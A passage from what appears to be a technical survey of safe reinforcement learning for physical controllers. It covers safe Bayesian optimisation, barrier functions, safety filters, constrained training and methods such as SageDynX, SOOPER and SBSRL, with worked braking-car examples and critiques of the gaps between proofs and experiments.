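| Slope bound used | Rounds until growth stopped | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

Overestimating the bound by 10% only slowed the growth, but overestimating it by 16% stopped the growth almost at once. The change is probably so sudden because the states lie on a grid of whole numbers. One step away from a measured pair, bounds of 1.73 and 1.90 both leave 9 possible next states, whereas a bound of 2.00 leaves 13, as many as the initial model already allowed.

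Initial knowledge had a similar effect. SEE started with an exact model of a small region around the resting state. It found 0.4% of the safe zone when this region had a radius of 1, and the whole zone when the region's states extended to a radius of 2.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues advise overestimating smoothness bounds when in doubt, and expect this to slow exploration. The double integrator shows that overestimating them can prevent almost all exploration.

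### Error bands that are too narrow

Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune deep brain stimulation, so it matters whether the safety guarantee holds in the software. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that it usually doesn't, because all the implementations they knew of used a rule of thumb in place of the error band that the proof requires.

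The choice of multiplier for the band can decide whether a test takes place. In Prajapat and colleagues' method, described earlier, the multiplier is the complexity bound B plus a square root. With one unknown function, B = 2, a determinant term of 5 and δ = 1%, it is 2 + √(5 + 9.2), or 5.8. Suppose an untested setting has a predicted margin of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The proper multiplier gives a lower bound of −0.08, so the setting is off limits. With a fixed multiplier of 2, as in the 2017 pendulum simulation, the bound is 0.3 and the algorithm runs the test.

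Engineers take the shortcut because the older theoretical bands can be so wide that they prevent any exploration. Fiedler and colleagues propose Real-β-SafeOpt, which uses newer, tighter bounds and keeps the proof intact. It still needs a valid B, which they consider very difficult to derive from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites experiments in which an invalid B led to significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on B.

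Fiedler and colleagues' second algorithm, LoSBO, removes B from the safety rule. It certifies a′ from a measured margin y if

y − E − L · |a − a′| ≥ 0

where E is the largest possible measurement error. With y = 0.5, E = 0.1 and L = 2, a test certifies settings up to 0.2 away. The Gaussian process still helps to choose the tests, but if it is wrong it can only waste them. In simulations LoSBO was safe and also performed better than SafeOpt-type algorithms on several classes of function.

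This replaces one unknown constant, B, with two others, E and L. An engineer can often read E off a sensor's data sheet, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is about as hard to estimate as B. That paper estimates B from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *PACSBO* (2024) also works without a bound supplied in advance. Such estimates still rest on an assumption that can't be checked against the data, as does Chakrabarty and colleagues' estimate of steepness.

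As with a filter, the engineer can count how often measurements fall outside the predicted band. The engineer should do this while the tests are still well inside the safe set, because later tests lie close to its edge, where even the first wrong prediction may cause an accident.

### Growth that stops early

When the safe set stops growing, the margins at its outermost settings help show whether it has reached its true edge. Near a true edge, the margins are close to zero. If they are still large, the slope bound is probably too high or the grid too coarse. In the first example, a margin of 0.5 certified settings up to 0.25 away. If the grid points were 0.3 apart, no other point would be within that distance, and the algorithm would stop after one test even though the margin there was still 0.5.

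Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high slope bound and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, but never below the true value. Renewed growth of the safe set is no evidence that the new bound is valid, because growth looks the same when the bound is too low. For example, if the true slope is 2 and the engineer has lowered the bound to 1, a margin of 0.5 certifies settings 0.5 away, where the true margin may be −0.5. The engineer needs a separate reason to believe the bound, such as a physical limit on the forces involved.

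Computation also limits how far the safe set can grow. SafeOpt searches a finite list of combinations of settings, and this list grows exponentially with the number of settings. The grids used in reachability analysis grow the same way with the number of state variables. Fiedler and colleagues' third algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, does not need such a list and works with a moderate number of settings.

The grid in the Lyapunov method grows even faster. Suppose each state variable has a range of 2 units and τ is 0.01, measured as the sum of the differences in all variables. One variable then needs 100 grid points, and four need about 26 billion.

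SEE's worst-case number of operations grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs and the cube of the number of possible next states per pair. The double integrator has 6,355 pairs with up to 13 next states each, so the bound is about 600 trillion operations. Halving the grid spacing for position, speed and action would multiply this bound by roughly 33,000. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the tables with neural networks, but their proofs don't cover the errors the networks would introduce.

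## Keeping the learned controller safe in use

Once the braking car has measured its brakes often enough, its designers have to decide what to do with the learning algorithm. They can switch it off, freeze the policy and try to certify that policy. They can keep the safety filter, so that safety does not depend on the policy. Or they can let the controller keep adapting, but then a certificate for one policy no longer applies after the next update.

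Freezing a policy can change it. Many algorithms train a policy that picks actions at random, then run only its average action afterwards. A policy that randomly passes an obstacle on the left or the right may be safe, while its average action drives straight into the obstacle. A certificate therefore has to cover the version that will run.

### Training under a limit on expected cost

Methods that promise safety only after convergence often use constrained training. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, and C(π) its expected total cost, for example the number of unsafe steps per run. The designer chooses a limit d, and the algorithm tries to solve

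maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A common approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a price λ on cost. The algorithm improves the policy for the objective

J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

and then raises λ if the cost is above d, or lowers it if the cost is below. The price rises only when the policy exceeds its limit, so violations during training are part of how the method works.

An optimal policy uses all the expected cost that the limit allows. Suppose the car can enter at 20 m/s, which is always safe, or at 28 m/s, which always ends in a crash. The reward is the entry speed, each crash has a cost of 1, and the limit d is 0.01. The best policy enters at 28 m/s in a randomly chosen 1% of runs. It meets the limit exactly and crashes about ten times in 1,000 runs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to limits on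 expected cost for this reason.

Setting d to zero would rule out every crash, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. But the algorithms estimate the cost from samples and meet the limit only approximately. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, trained a simulated robot to drive to goals among eight pillars, with the limit set to zero. The final policies touched a pillar for an average of 0.57 steps per episode with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a widely used algorithm, and 0.66 with the Lagrangian method. A third constrained algorithm averaged 6.6 steps, twice as many as an unconstrained one. These averages come from only two training runs per algorithm, so the ranking is uncertain, but none of the three constrained algorithms came close to zero.

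Some methods aim for safety at every step instead. Zhao and colleagues describe one method that learns a separate penalty weight for each state, and others that train a critic, a network that predicts whether an action will lead to a violation. Their overview covers seven methods meant to be safe once training has converged, and six of them have no theoretical guarantee of safety at every step. A filter based on a learned critic could guarantee this only if the critic were perfect.

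Convergence can also take longer than the training budget allows. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, CPO was still improving when the other algorithms had levelled off. A guarantee about the converged policy does not apply if training stops before convergence.

### Checking a certificate one step at a time

A barrier function can certify a finished policy without very long simulations, because its conditions concern only one step at a time. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) obtain one from ordinary reinforcement learning. They give a reward of 1 for every safe step, multiply rewards k steps ahead by 0.99ᵏ, and end the episode at the first violation. Under the best policy, a state from which the system can stay safe forever then has a value of 100, and a state from which it must fail within ten steps has a value of at most 9.6. The value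 minus a threshold between these numbers is a valid barrier function. Because the gap is about 90, a learned value can be off by up to about 45 in every state and still give a valid barrier with a suitable threshold.

Nobody knows the largest error over all states, so Tan and colleagues sampled states and counted how many met the barrier conditions. On a simulated cart-pole, a standard network produced a policy that scored 493 out of 500, but the conditions held in only 48% of the sampled states. Restricting the network's output to the range of possible values raised that share to 75%. The high score did not reveal the failures because it reflects only the states that a good policy visits.

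If 10,000 random states all pass the check, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.03% of all states fail, but the running system may spend much of its time in those states. The conditions also require only that some action keeps the system safe, and the frozen policy may choose one that doesn't. To certify the policy, the engineer has to run the check with the policy's own actions.

### Kernel-based safe exploration

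Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn a policy and a barrier together for systems with unknown, random dynamics. Their barrier B has the opposite sign convention from h, so it is low in safe states and high in unsafe ones. It is never negative, and it has to meet three conditions:

- B is at most η in the starting state.
- B is at least ν in every unsafe state, where ν is larger than η.
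- From any state, B rises by at most c per step on average under the policy.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

(η + cT) / ν

The bound holds because B averages at most η + cT after T steps, and a quantity that is never negative can't often be far above its average. With η = 0.05, ν = 1 and c = 0.0001, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 15%. Over 10,000 steps the formula gives 105%, which no longer limits the risk. Unless c is zero, a certificate of this kind is useful only for a limited number of steps.

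To check the third condition, the KBSE method must estimate the average next value of B. It takes a weighted sum of B over recorded next states, giving most of the weight to records whose state and action resemble the current ones. It then adds a margin ε · b for estimation error, where b is an upper bound on how complicated B is and ε shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

In seven simulated tasks, the reported safety probabilities for KBSE ranged from 57% to 97% per episode. Its final policies had no violations in tests of five tasks, including Ant, a four-legged robot, where the policy also earned about four times the reward of the best competing algorithm. All the average test costs are multiples of 0.2, which suggests five test episodes per task. Five episodes without a violation are compatible with a true risk of up to 45% per episode.

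Training on Ant produced 105,113 violations in 600,000 steps, 90% of them in roughly the first half. KBSE corrects an action only when the state is already unsafe, so despite its name it is better suited to assessing the final policy than to protecting exploration.

The reported probabilities are also probably not proven bounds. The theorem behind them requires each state to have some action that keeps the rise of B within c, but it doesn't require the learned policy to take that action. The printed formula for c also uses the lowest value over all states, when the condition needs the highest.

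A rough calculation shows how much this matters. B can't be expected to fall further in the state where it is lowest, so c must be at least about ε · b, and b can't be smaller than ν. Even if all 600,000 training steps counted as records, ε would be about 0.0075 at the stated confidence of 99.999%. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, this margin alone would bring the limit on the probability to 7.5, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The percentages are therefore better treated as estimates. Majumdar and colleagues also caution that if the kernel can't represent the true dynamics, the guarantee applies only to the best approximation the kernel can represent.

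Conformal prediction also gives a statistical bound. It uses a model's errors on held-out data to bound its errors on new data from the same source. *CrossSafe* (2026) cites several methods that use conformal prediction to give learned filters probabilistic guarantees.

### Keeping the filter

The policy needs no certificate when a filter is in place. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares the same robot policies with and without a filter. Without the filter, the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time and every run contained a violation. The filter eliminated the violations, and the robot still completed about 80% of its tasks. This filter slows the robot along its planned path instead of pushing it off the path, which may explain why task performance did not suffer.

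Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce performance in the long run. Their proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so the algorithm learns to control a machine that blocks unsafe commands. If the filter intervenes only when an action would take the machine out of the largest safe set, the best policy for the filtered machine, run through the same filter, performs as well as the best safe policy. Real filters usually intervene more often. In simulated driving tasks, a filter that checked whether the car could still stop allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the policies earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. A filter that relied on a learned value function allowed some violations.

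The proof requires the same filter in training and in use. A policy trained without the filter may keep outputting unsafe actions. According to *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), frequent corrections by the filter can move the system far from its intended behaviour. Engineers who add a filter to a finished policy can train the policy further with the filter running, as in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026).

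The main arguments against keeping the filter are practical. It needs computing time at every step, accurate measurements of the state and a good model. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a humanoid robot was a particularly hard test because its model was inaccurate. Because of such difficulties, some researchers train a policy with a filter and then remove it.

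### Removing the filter

When the robot from the section on filters is 2 m from the wall, a policy that requests 5 m/s earns the same reward as one that requests 2 m/s, because the filter sends 2 m/s to the motor in both cases. In Oh and colleagues' notation, the reward for a request a in state s is r(s, φ(s, a)), where φ is the filter. Because this reward depends only on the corrected action, training does not favour the lower request. Once the engineers remove the filter, the first policy sends 5 m/s to the motor, and if it keeps doing so, the robot hits the wall 0.4 seconds later.

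Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, address this by penalising unsafe requests while the filter corrects them. For the robot at the wall, with v the requested speed and u the corrected one, their extra reward is

min(αd − v, 0) + exp(−(v − u)²/σ²) − 1

The first term penalises a request in proportion to how far it breaks the barrier condition. The rest penalises the size of the correction, by at most 1. With α = 1 and σ = 0.5, the total penalty is zero for a request for 2 m/s, 0.35 for 2.2 m/s and 4 for 5 m/s. In their navigation task, the researchers multiplied the total by 100, so the penalty for the last request would be 400, while the reward for a step towards the goal was at most 20.

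For this to work, the training data must contain the requested action, to which the penalty applies, as well as the executed one.

In tests of the idea, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter kept in use | No filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
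| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained with no protection, which had at least experienced collisions. The penalty accounts for almost all of the improvement, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is no larger than chance would produce in 1,000 trials. The filter made training faster and prevented violations during it, and may have added some robustness. When the researchers added random disturbances, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the penalty-only policy.

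Even for the best policy, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. That increase would not be worth accepting on any machine that can run the filter.

The paper's theorem applies to a controller that already meets the barrier condition in continuous time, and shows that the condition still nearly holds when the controller acts in short time steps. This justifies the simple filter used in training, but the theorem doesn't cover the policy without its filter. *HULK* (2026) trains a humanoid robot with the same kind of penalty, then removes the filter, and acknowledges that the resulting policy does not inherit the guarantee.

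Yang, Werner and colleagues also ran their policies without a filter on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. Using a camera to locate obstacles, the robot walked around them even when the operator steered it straight at them. It also climbed stairs by feel alone, including steps 30 cm high, where a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. The paper doesn't report how many attempts the robot made or how often it failed.

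### An imaginary cost

The size of a correction is a crude measure of danger. S-3PO, the algorithm by Li and colleagues, instead uses a simulator to compare the next states that the requested and corrected actions would produce. The difference in danger between these states is the "imaginary" cost. The robot 2 m from the wall would be 1.5 m away after a tenth of a second at the requested 5 m/s, but 1.8 m away after the corrected action. If danger is measured by closeness to the wall, the imaginary cost is 0.3 m. In one task, this cost led to fewer violations than one based on the size of the correction.

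S-3PO then trains the policy so that the expected largest imaginary cost in a run is zero. This single constraint replaces a separate one for every step.

In the task with eight pillars, the safeguard intervened in 2% of steps at the end of training with S-3PO, compared with 35% for a policy trained with the safeguard alone. In tests without the safeguard, S-3PO's policy touched a pillar for an average of 0.015 steps per episode, compared with 0.69 for the other policy, but it earned 22% less reward. At 50 decisions per second, 2% of steps still means one intervention per second, so the policy had not fully learned to do without the safeguard.

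The method failed on a simulated two-legged walker. Without the safeguard, its average cost was 0.34, higher than the 0.24 of an algorithm with no safety measures. With the safeguard on, the cost was still 0.27, although Li and colleagues say the method has zero violations in training. Their proof for the safeguard assumes an exact simulator, vanishingly short time steps and at most one dangerous obstacle at a time. Their guarantee for the policy holds only "in expectation", so a very safe outcome in one case can offset an unsafe one in another.

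Penalties of this kind are better used to reduce the filter's interventions than to replace the filter. A policy that rarely needs correction loses little performance to the filter, and the filter can still catch the cases that training missed.

### When the system changes after training

All these guarantees assume that the system in use behaves like the one that produced the data. For filters, Oh and colleagues state that the dynamics and the set of failure states must stay the same. As long as they do, one filter can be used for any number of tasks. A certificate for a frozen policy becomes invalid more easily.

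| Change | Certificate for a frozen policy | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wear, or a new payload | Lapses, unless its error bounds allowed for the change | Lapses, unless its error bounds allowed for the change |
| A new obstacle or limit | Lapses | Needs a new safe set |
| A new task | Lapses if the task needs a new policy | Still valid |
| Further learning | Lapses with the first update | Still valid if the filter's own model is unchanged |

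*AnySafe* (2025) reduces the problem of new limits with a filter that takes the constraint as an input, so an operator can change it while the robot is running. In tests, the filter performed about as well as one trained for a single fixed constraint. But when it was trained on too narrow a range of constraints, it did not generalise to others.

Wear is harder to notice than a new obstacle. Suppose the car has measured a braking strength of 6.25 m/s² over 1,000 runs, and enters at 24 m/s to keep a small margin. At that speed it needs at least 5.76 m/s². If the brakes then start to lose 0.01 m/s² per run, the margin is gone after 49 runs, but the average over all runs has fallen only to 6.24 m/s². A model that weights all its data equally would still produce a narrow error band around an outdated value.

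Recent data reveal the change early enough. If a single measurement has a typical error of 0.2 m/s², the average of the last 20 runs has an error of about 0.045 m/s². After about 23 runs, this average falls below the old value by three times that error. The brakes still deliver 6.02 m/s² at that point, and the car stops 2 m short of the wall.

New operating conditions and wear show up differently, so an engineer needs to monitor both the width of the Gaussian process's error band and the measurements that fall outside it. If a drone starts to fly faster than it did in training, it enters states with few data, and a well-tuned Gaussian process gives a wide error band there before anything has gone wrong. With worn brakes, the states are familiar and the band stays narrow, so the only evidence is that measurements keep falling outside it on the same side. After a change of task, the engineer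 can also track how often the safety filter intervenes, because a policy that outputs unfamiliar actions will trigger it more often.

A controller that keeps adapting can follow such changes if it discounts old data, but this widens its error bands. An average over 20 runs is about seven times less precise than one over 1,000, and more data will not help if the system has changed in the meantime. The car therefore has to keep a larger margin for as long as it runs.

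The controller has in effect returned to exploration when the models that fit its recent data again imply different behaviour. For the car, this happens when recent measurements no longer rule out a braking strength below 5.76 m/s². The car should then slow to a speed that is safe for every braking strength that is now plausible. The original 20 m/s is safe if the brakes still deliver at least 4 m/s². But if the engineer derived the 4 m/s² figure from new brakes, wear can invalidate it too, and the car then has no speed that is proven safe.

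## Carrying one guarantee through all three phases

The best argument that one method can cover the whole run is that all three phases can share a single cause of failure. If a controller takes only actions that are safe under every plausible model, as in Lew and colleagues' method, it can violate a constraint only when its set of plausible models does not contain the true system. This is a single event with a single probability, regardless of the number of phases.

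Saligrama proves a result of this kind for systems like the braking car.

### The braking car from the first run to the thousandth

The car starts each run 50 m from the wall. Its true braking strength is 6.25 m/s², but the controller knows only that the value lies between 4 and 8. Each run adds one measurement of the braking strength, with a typical error of 1 m/s². Saligrama's lower-confidence rule averages the n measurements so far, subtracts a margin b, and chooses the entry speed as if the result were the true value. If the result is below 4, the rule uses 4. The margin is

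b(n) = √( 2(n + 1) · ln( √(n + 1) / δ ) ) / n

where δ, the failure probability for the whole run, is 0.001. (The general formula also has a tuning constant, the mixture scale, which is 1 here.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within b of the truth after every run, for as long as the car operates. The table gives the speeds for a car whose average happens to equal the truth.

| Runs completed | Margin b (m/s²) | Assumed braking strength (m/s²) | Next entry speed (m/s) | Distance the car needs (m) |
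|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no data | 4.00 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 4.05 | 20.1 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 4.91 | 22.2 | 39.3 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 5.82 | 24.1 | 46.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 6.11 | 24.7 | 48.8 |

The best safe speed is 25 m/s. The car stays at 20 m/s for the first four runs because there are too few measurements to rule out the weakest brakes. Its speed then rises under the same rule, without a separate exploration period. The margin never reaches zero, so the formula that protected the car at the start still applies during exploitation.

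In practice the average will be somewhat off. After 100 runs, the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.43 in either direction, which puts the next entry speed between 23.2 and 25 m/s. If the guarantee had to hold only after the hundredth run, rather than after every run, the margin could be 0.31 and the car would enter about 0.25 m/s faster. If the car used the plain average with no margin, the chance of at least one crash would be 82% within ten runs and 94% within 100, by Saligrama's formula.

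Saligrama's recovery theorem states when a rule like this is safe and also catches up with a controller that knew the truth from the start. It has four main conditions:

- The unknown number stays fixed.
- A run planned for any value at or below the truth is safe, and ends where the next run can start.
- The performance lost in a run is limited by how far the assumed value lies below the true one.
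- Rewards are bounded, and the first run yields a measurement.

The probability of any violation is then at most δ. The expected regret over T runs is at most the sum of the losses caused by the margins, plus one term for the first run and another for the case in which the confidence bound fails. The last term grows in proportion to T · δ, so Saligrama sets δ = 1/T², and the car's total regret then grows roughly as √(T log T). For 1,000 runs, δ is one in a million, which would lower the speed after 100 runs by about 0.3 m/s. If δ stays at 0.001 and the averages equal the true values, the car loses about 0.55 m/s per run over its first 1,000 runs, compared with 5 m/s per run for a car that never learns.

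The result depends on the fact that full braking is both the safe action and the experiment that measures braking strength. Saligrama calls this alignment between safety and information. A run at 20 m/s measures braking strength as well as a run at 25 m/s, so testing at the lower speed doesn't slow learning. Each run also ends with the car parked and nothing used up, so the experimenter can return it to the start and repeat the experiment indefinitely.

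The theorem covers one unknown number, for which lower values are known to be more conservative. Saligrama states that extending it to several unknowns, or to runs without a reset, would require further arguments.

### Caution about safety, optimism about reward

A hovering drone is safe but learns little about fast flight. Controllers for systems like this have to explore deliberately to collect data, and recent methods for doing so share a design.

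These methods keep one set of plausible models and use it in two ways. They are cautious about what the controller may do, allowing a plan only if it is safe under every model in the set. They are optimistic about what is worth trying, judging it by the reward the controller could earn if the most favourable plausible model were true. An optimistic mistake wastes time but causes no violation, because the plan has already passed the cautious test. A backup that works under all plausible models must remain within reach throughout.

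In the car example, the best plausible brakes would allow 28.3 m/s at switch-on and the worst only 20 m/s, so learning can gain at most 8.3 m/s. These speeds converge as the set of plausible models shrinks. Once they are nearly equal, the controller can stop exploring, even if it has not identified the true model exactly.

### Learning even when the plan goes wrong

Prajapat and colleagues apply this design to a system that runs without interruption and can't be reset. Because the system's dynamics are unknown, their controller can't steer it exactly to the state chosen for learning. SafeOpt avoids this difficulty because it can run exactly the setting it selects.

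The controller searches for a policy for the next H steps. The policy must keep the system within the constraints and end in a known safe set under every plausible model and every possible disturbance. Under at least one plausible model, it must also take the system through a state where the error band is at least ε_d wide.

If the real system follows the predicted path, it takes a measurement in that uncertain state. If it drifts off the path, the drift is informative too, because a prediction can only fail by much more than the noise if the model was uncertain somewhere along the way. The proof makes this exact. At least one measurement comes from a place where the band is at least ε_c wide, provided that

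ε_d = ε_c + L_w · S · (ε_c + η), with S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)ᴴ⁻¹

Here η is the largest disturbance, L bounds how much the controlled system magnifies a small difference in one step, and L_w bounds how quickly the width of the band changes from place to place. With L + L_w = 1.2, L_w = 0.1, H = 20, ε_c = 0.01 and η = 0.001, ε_d is about 0.21. The controller must therefore aim for places where the band is over 20 times as wide as the one it is guaranteed to measure. When L + L_w exceeds 1, this factor grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

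Only a limited number of such measurements is possible before the bands become narrow everywhere the controller can safely go. Exploring all these places first would be slow, so the full algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as far as the task requires:

1. It computes the highest reward that any plausible model permits.
2. It computes the highest reward it can guarantee with a policy that is safe under all plausible models. This is the reward predicted by the average model, minus an allowance for model error.
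3. If the two are close enough, it returns to the safe set and runs the guaranteed policy from then on.
4. Otherwise it follows a safe plan towards an uncertain place, ideally near the optimistic path, until it has an informative measurement. It then updates the model and plans again from where it is.

Between experiments, the system needs a plan for returning to the safe set but does not have to carry it out. The previous plan stays valid after each update because the set of plausible models shrinks.

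The engineer must start with a safe set and a controller that keeps the system inside it, with some margin, under every plausible model. The controller must also be able to steer the system between any two states in the set within a limited time. The engineer must also supply the complexity bound B, the slope bounds and a hard limit on disturbances. The reward theorem also requires that the dynamics inside the set are already known to within ε_c.

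In return, the theorem covers the whole run with one δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system meets its constraints at all times, every optimisation problem the algorithm must solve has a solution, exploration ends after a finite number of updates, and the final policy is close to the best. The comparison includes only policies that return to the safe set, keep a distance ε from the constraints, and connect to the initial safe policies through a continuous chain of safe ones, so the method, like SafeOpt, can't cross an unsafe gap. The performance claim also covers only H steps at a time, and ε can't be smaller than a certain multiple of the largest disturbance.

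Prajapat and colleagues also prove a minimum number of measurements that any algorithm with such a guarantee needs. For the squared exponential kernel and n state variables, this minimum contains the factor (ln 1/ε)ⁿᐟ² for a function with B = 1, while the number SageDynX may need contains (ln 1/ε)²ⁿ. They correctly describe the two numbers as matching up to logarithmic factors, but with four state variables and ε = 0.01 these factors are about 21 and 200,000.

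The tests of SageDynX used simulated models of a drone with six state variables and a racing car with four, and ten random seeds for each. One competing controller did not learn, and the other explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before starting the task. SageDynX ended with about a tenth of the regret of either competitor, where regret is measured as the distance from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX took 32 milliseconds to compute a sequence of actions for the car.

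The theorem does not cover these runs. The planner checks a finite number of models drawn from the Gaussian process, so the proof requires tighter constraints to allow for the models not drawn. In the experiments, the researchers left out this tightening and chose the number of models so that the constraints held. They also optimised fixed sequences of actions, whereas the theory uses policies that react to the state. In a further test with a pendulum, the model started with 27 measurements spread over the whole permitted range of angles, speeds and accelerations. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but on a real machine someone would have to collect them safely before the safe learning began.

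In these experiments, SageDynX always uses Gaussian processes or similar models with a fixed number of basis functions, not neural networks. According to Prajapat and colleagues, another kind of model could replace them if it had an error bound that holds at all times, but ordinary neural networks don't come with one.

### Falling back on a prior policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete policy that may perform poorly but must meet the constraint under every initially plausible model. An engineer could train this prior policy in a simulator or from recorded data, with extra caution to allow for errors in either. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, runs a learned policy and switches to the prior policy whenever the risk becomes too high.

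The constraint is a budget d for the expected total cost of an episode, in which a cost at step t counts with weight γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate Q of the cost still to come, if the machine takes the proposed action now and follows the prior policy afterwards. The proposed action may go ahead only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q < d

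Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and γᵗ is 0.9. If Q is 5, the total is 8.5 and the learned policy keeps control. If Q is 7, the total is 10.3 and the prior policy takes over.

A pessimistic Q should reflect the worst plausible model, but finding that model is intractable. SOOPER instead uses the average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of every step. The proof requires this penalty to be very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, costs of at most 1, a noise level of 0.1 and a band of three standard deviations, the penalty is about 8,900 times the model's standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.001 therefore adds almost 9 to the cost of a single step, nearly the whole budget in the example.

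The learned policy trains on imagined runs in the learned model. An imagined run ends as soon as the rule would call the prior policy, and the learned policy then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there. The learned policy therefore benefits from keeping control only where it can do better. This also removes the constraint from training, so standard reinforcement learning can solve the training problem.

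A bonus for visiting uncertain states provides the optimism. It has to draw the system even to states with low predicted reward, because certifying the best policy as safe may require data from such states.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that total regret over N episodes grows more slowly than N, at a rate of √N times a factor for how much information the data can provide. ActSafe, by comparison, has a guarantee for its final performance but may perform arbitrarily badly while it explores.

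One easily missed assumption is that, from every state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the constraint. Otherwise the switching rule could interrupt the best policy for ever, even with a perfect model. This assumption would be hard to verify for states that the prior policy has never visited.

The neural-network version uses an ensemble and measures uncertainty by how much its members disagree. It also learns the cost function, which is assumed known in the theory. It therefore has no proven error band, so the safety theorem does not apply. The researchers tested it by training prior policies on inaccurate simulations of five tasks, then continuing training on the correct ones. SOOPER still stayed within the cost budget on all five and performed at least as well as the other algorithms that did so. It also stayed within budget on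 a pole-balancing task with camera images as input.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled racing car that has to reach a goal behind three tyres, with the controller making 60 decisions per second. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while the measured cost stayed within the budget. The car has to be returned to its starting area after every episode, and the researchers name learning without resets as an open problem.

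### Testing a policy on sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for the worst plausible model with a sample of models. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws M complete models from the Gaussian process before learning starts. After each episode, it clips every sampled model to the current error band so that the models stay consistent with the data. A policy may run only if its expected cost is at most d − Δ under all M models.

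The allowance Δ is needed because none of the samples will be exactly right. The proof requires at least one of them to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. With n state variables, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −n (B²/2 + φ(ζ)) ) )

where φ(ζ) grows as the required accuracy becomes finer. The allowance for the remaining error is

Δ = ζ · √n · T² · C / σ

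for episodes of T steps, costs of at most C per step and a noise level σ.

In a realistic case with four state variables, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, Δ is 200,000 times ζ, so for an allowance of 1 the sampled model must be accurate to within 0.000005 everywhere. With B = 2 and δ = 1%, the formula requires about 13,700 samples even with φ(ζ) set to zero, which ignores accuracy. With twelve state variables, it requires over 100 billion. Vignola and colleagues call their bound a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but this does not give the engineer a proven smaller number to use.

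SBSRL explores differently from the common design. It maximises the reward under the average model, subject to the condition that the predicted path passes through enough uncertainty, instead of using optimism or adding a bonus to the reward. If the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, the condition changes nothing. If no safe policy can meet the condition, there is nothing important left to learn, and the algorithm drops the condition and returns the best safe policy. SBSRL also has no backup that takes over during an episode, so safety depends on choosing a suitable policy beforehand and on the reset afterwards.

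At the start, SBSRL needs a prior model with a valid bound B on its error. This model must be good enough that at least one policy stays below the budget by some margin under every plausible model. Under the theorems, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy SBSRL runs then has an expected cost within the budget, exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, and the final policy is nearly the best that can be reached through a continuous chain of safe policies. The 2δ allows a failure probability of δ for the error band and another δ for the sampling.

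In simulations with Gaussian processes, SBSRL swung up a pendulum and a pole on a cart without exceeding its budget in any episode. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also approached the best performance faster than ActSafe, which explored for three or five episodes before it started on the task.

The neural-network version checks the constraint on every member of an ensemble. Nothing guarantees that any of these networks is close to the true dynamics, as the proof requires, so the proof does not cover this version. The researchers tested it on a racing car like the one used for SOOPER, starting from recorded trajectories of the real car. In three repetitions, it improved on the initial policy and kept the kinetic energy lost in collisions within its budget. Any budget above zero allows some contact with the tyres.

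### Expected costs over many episodes

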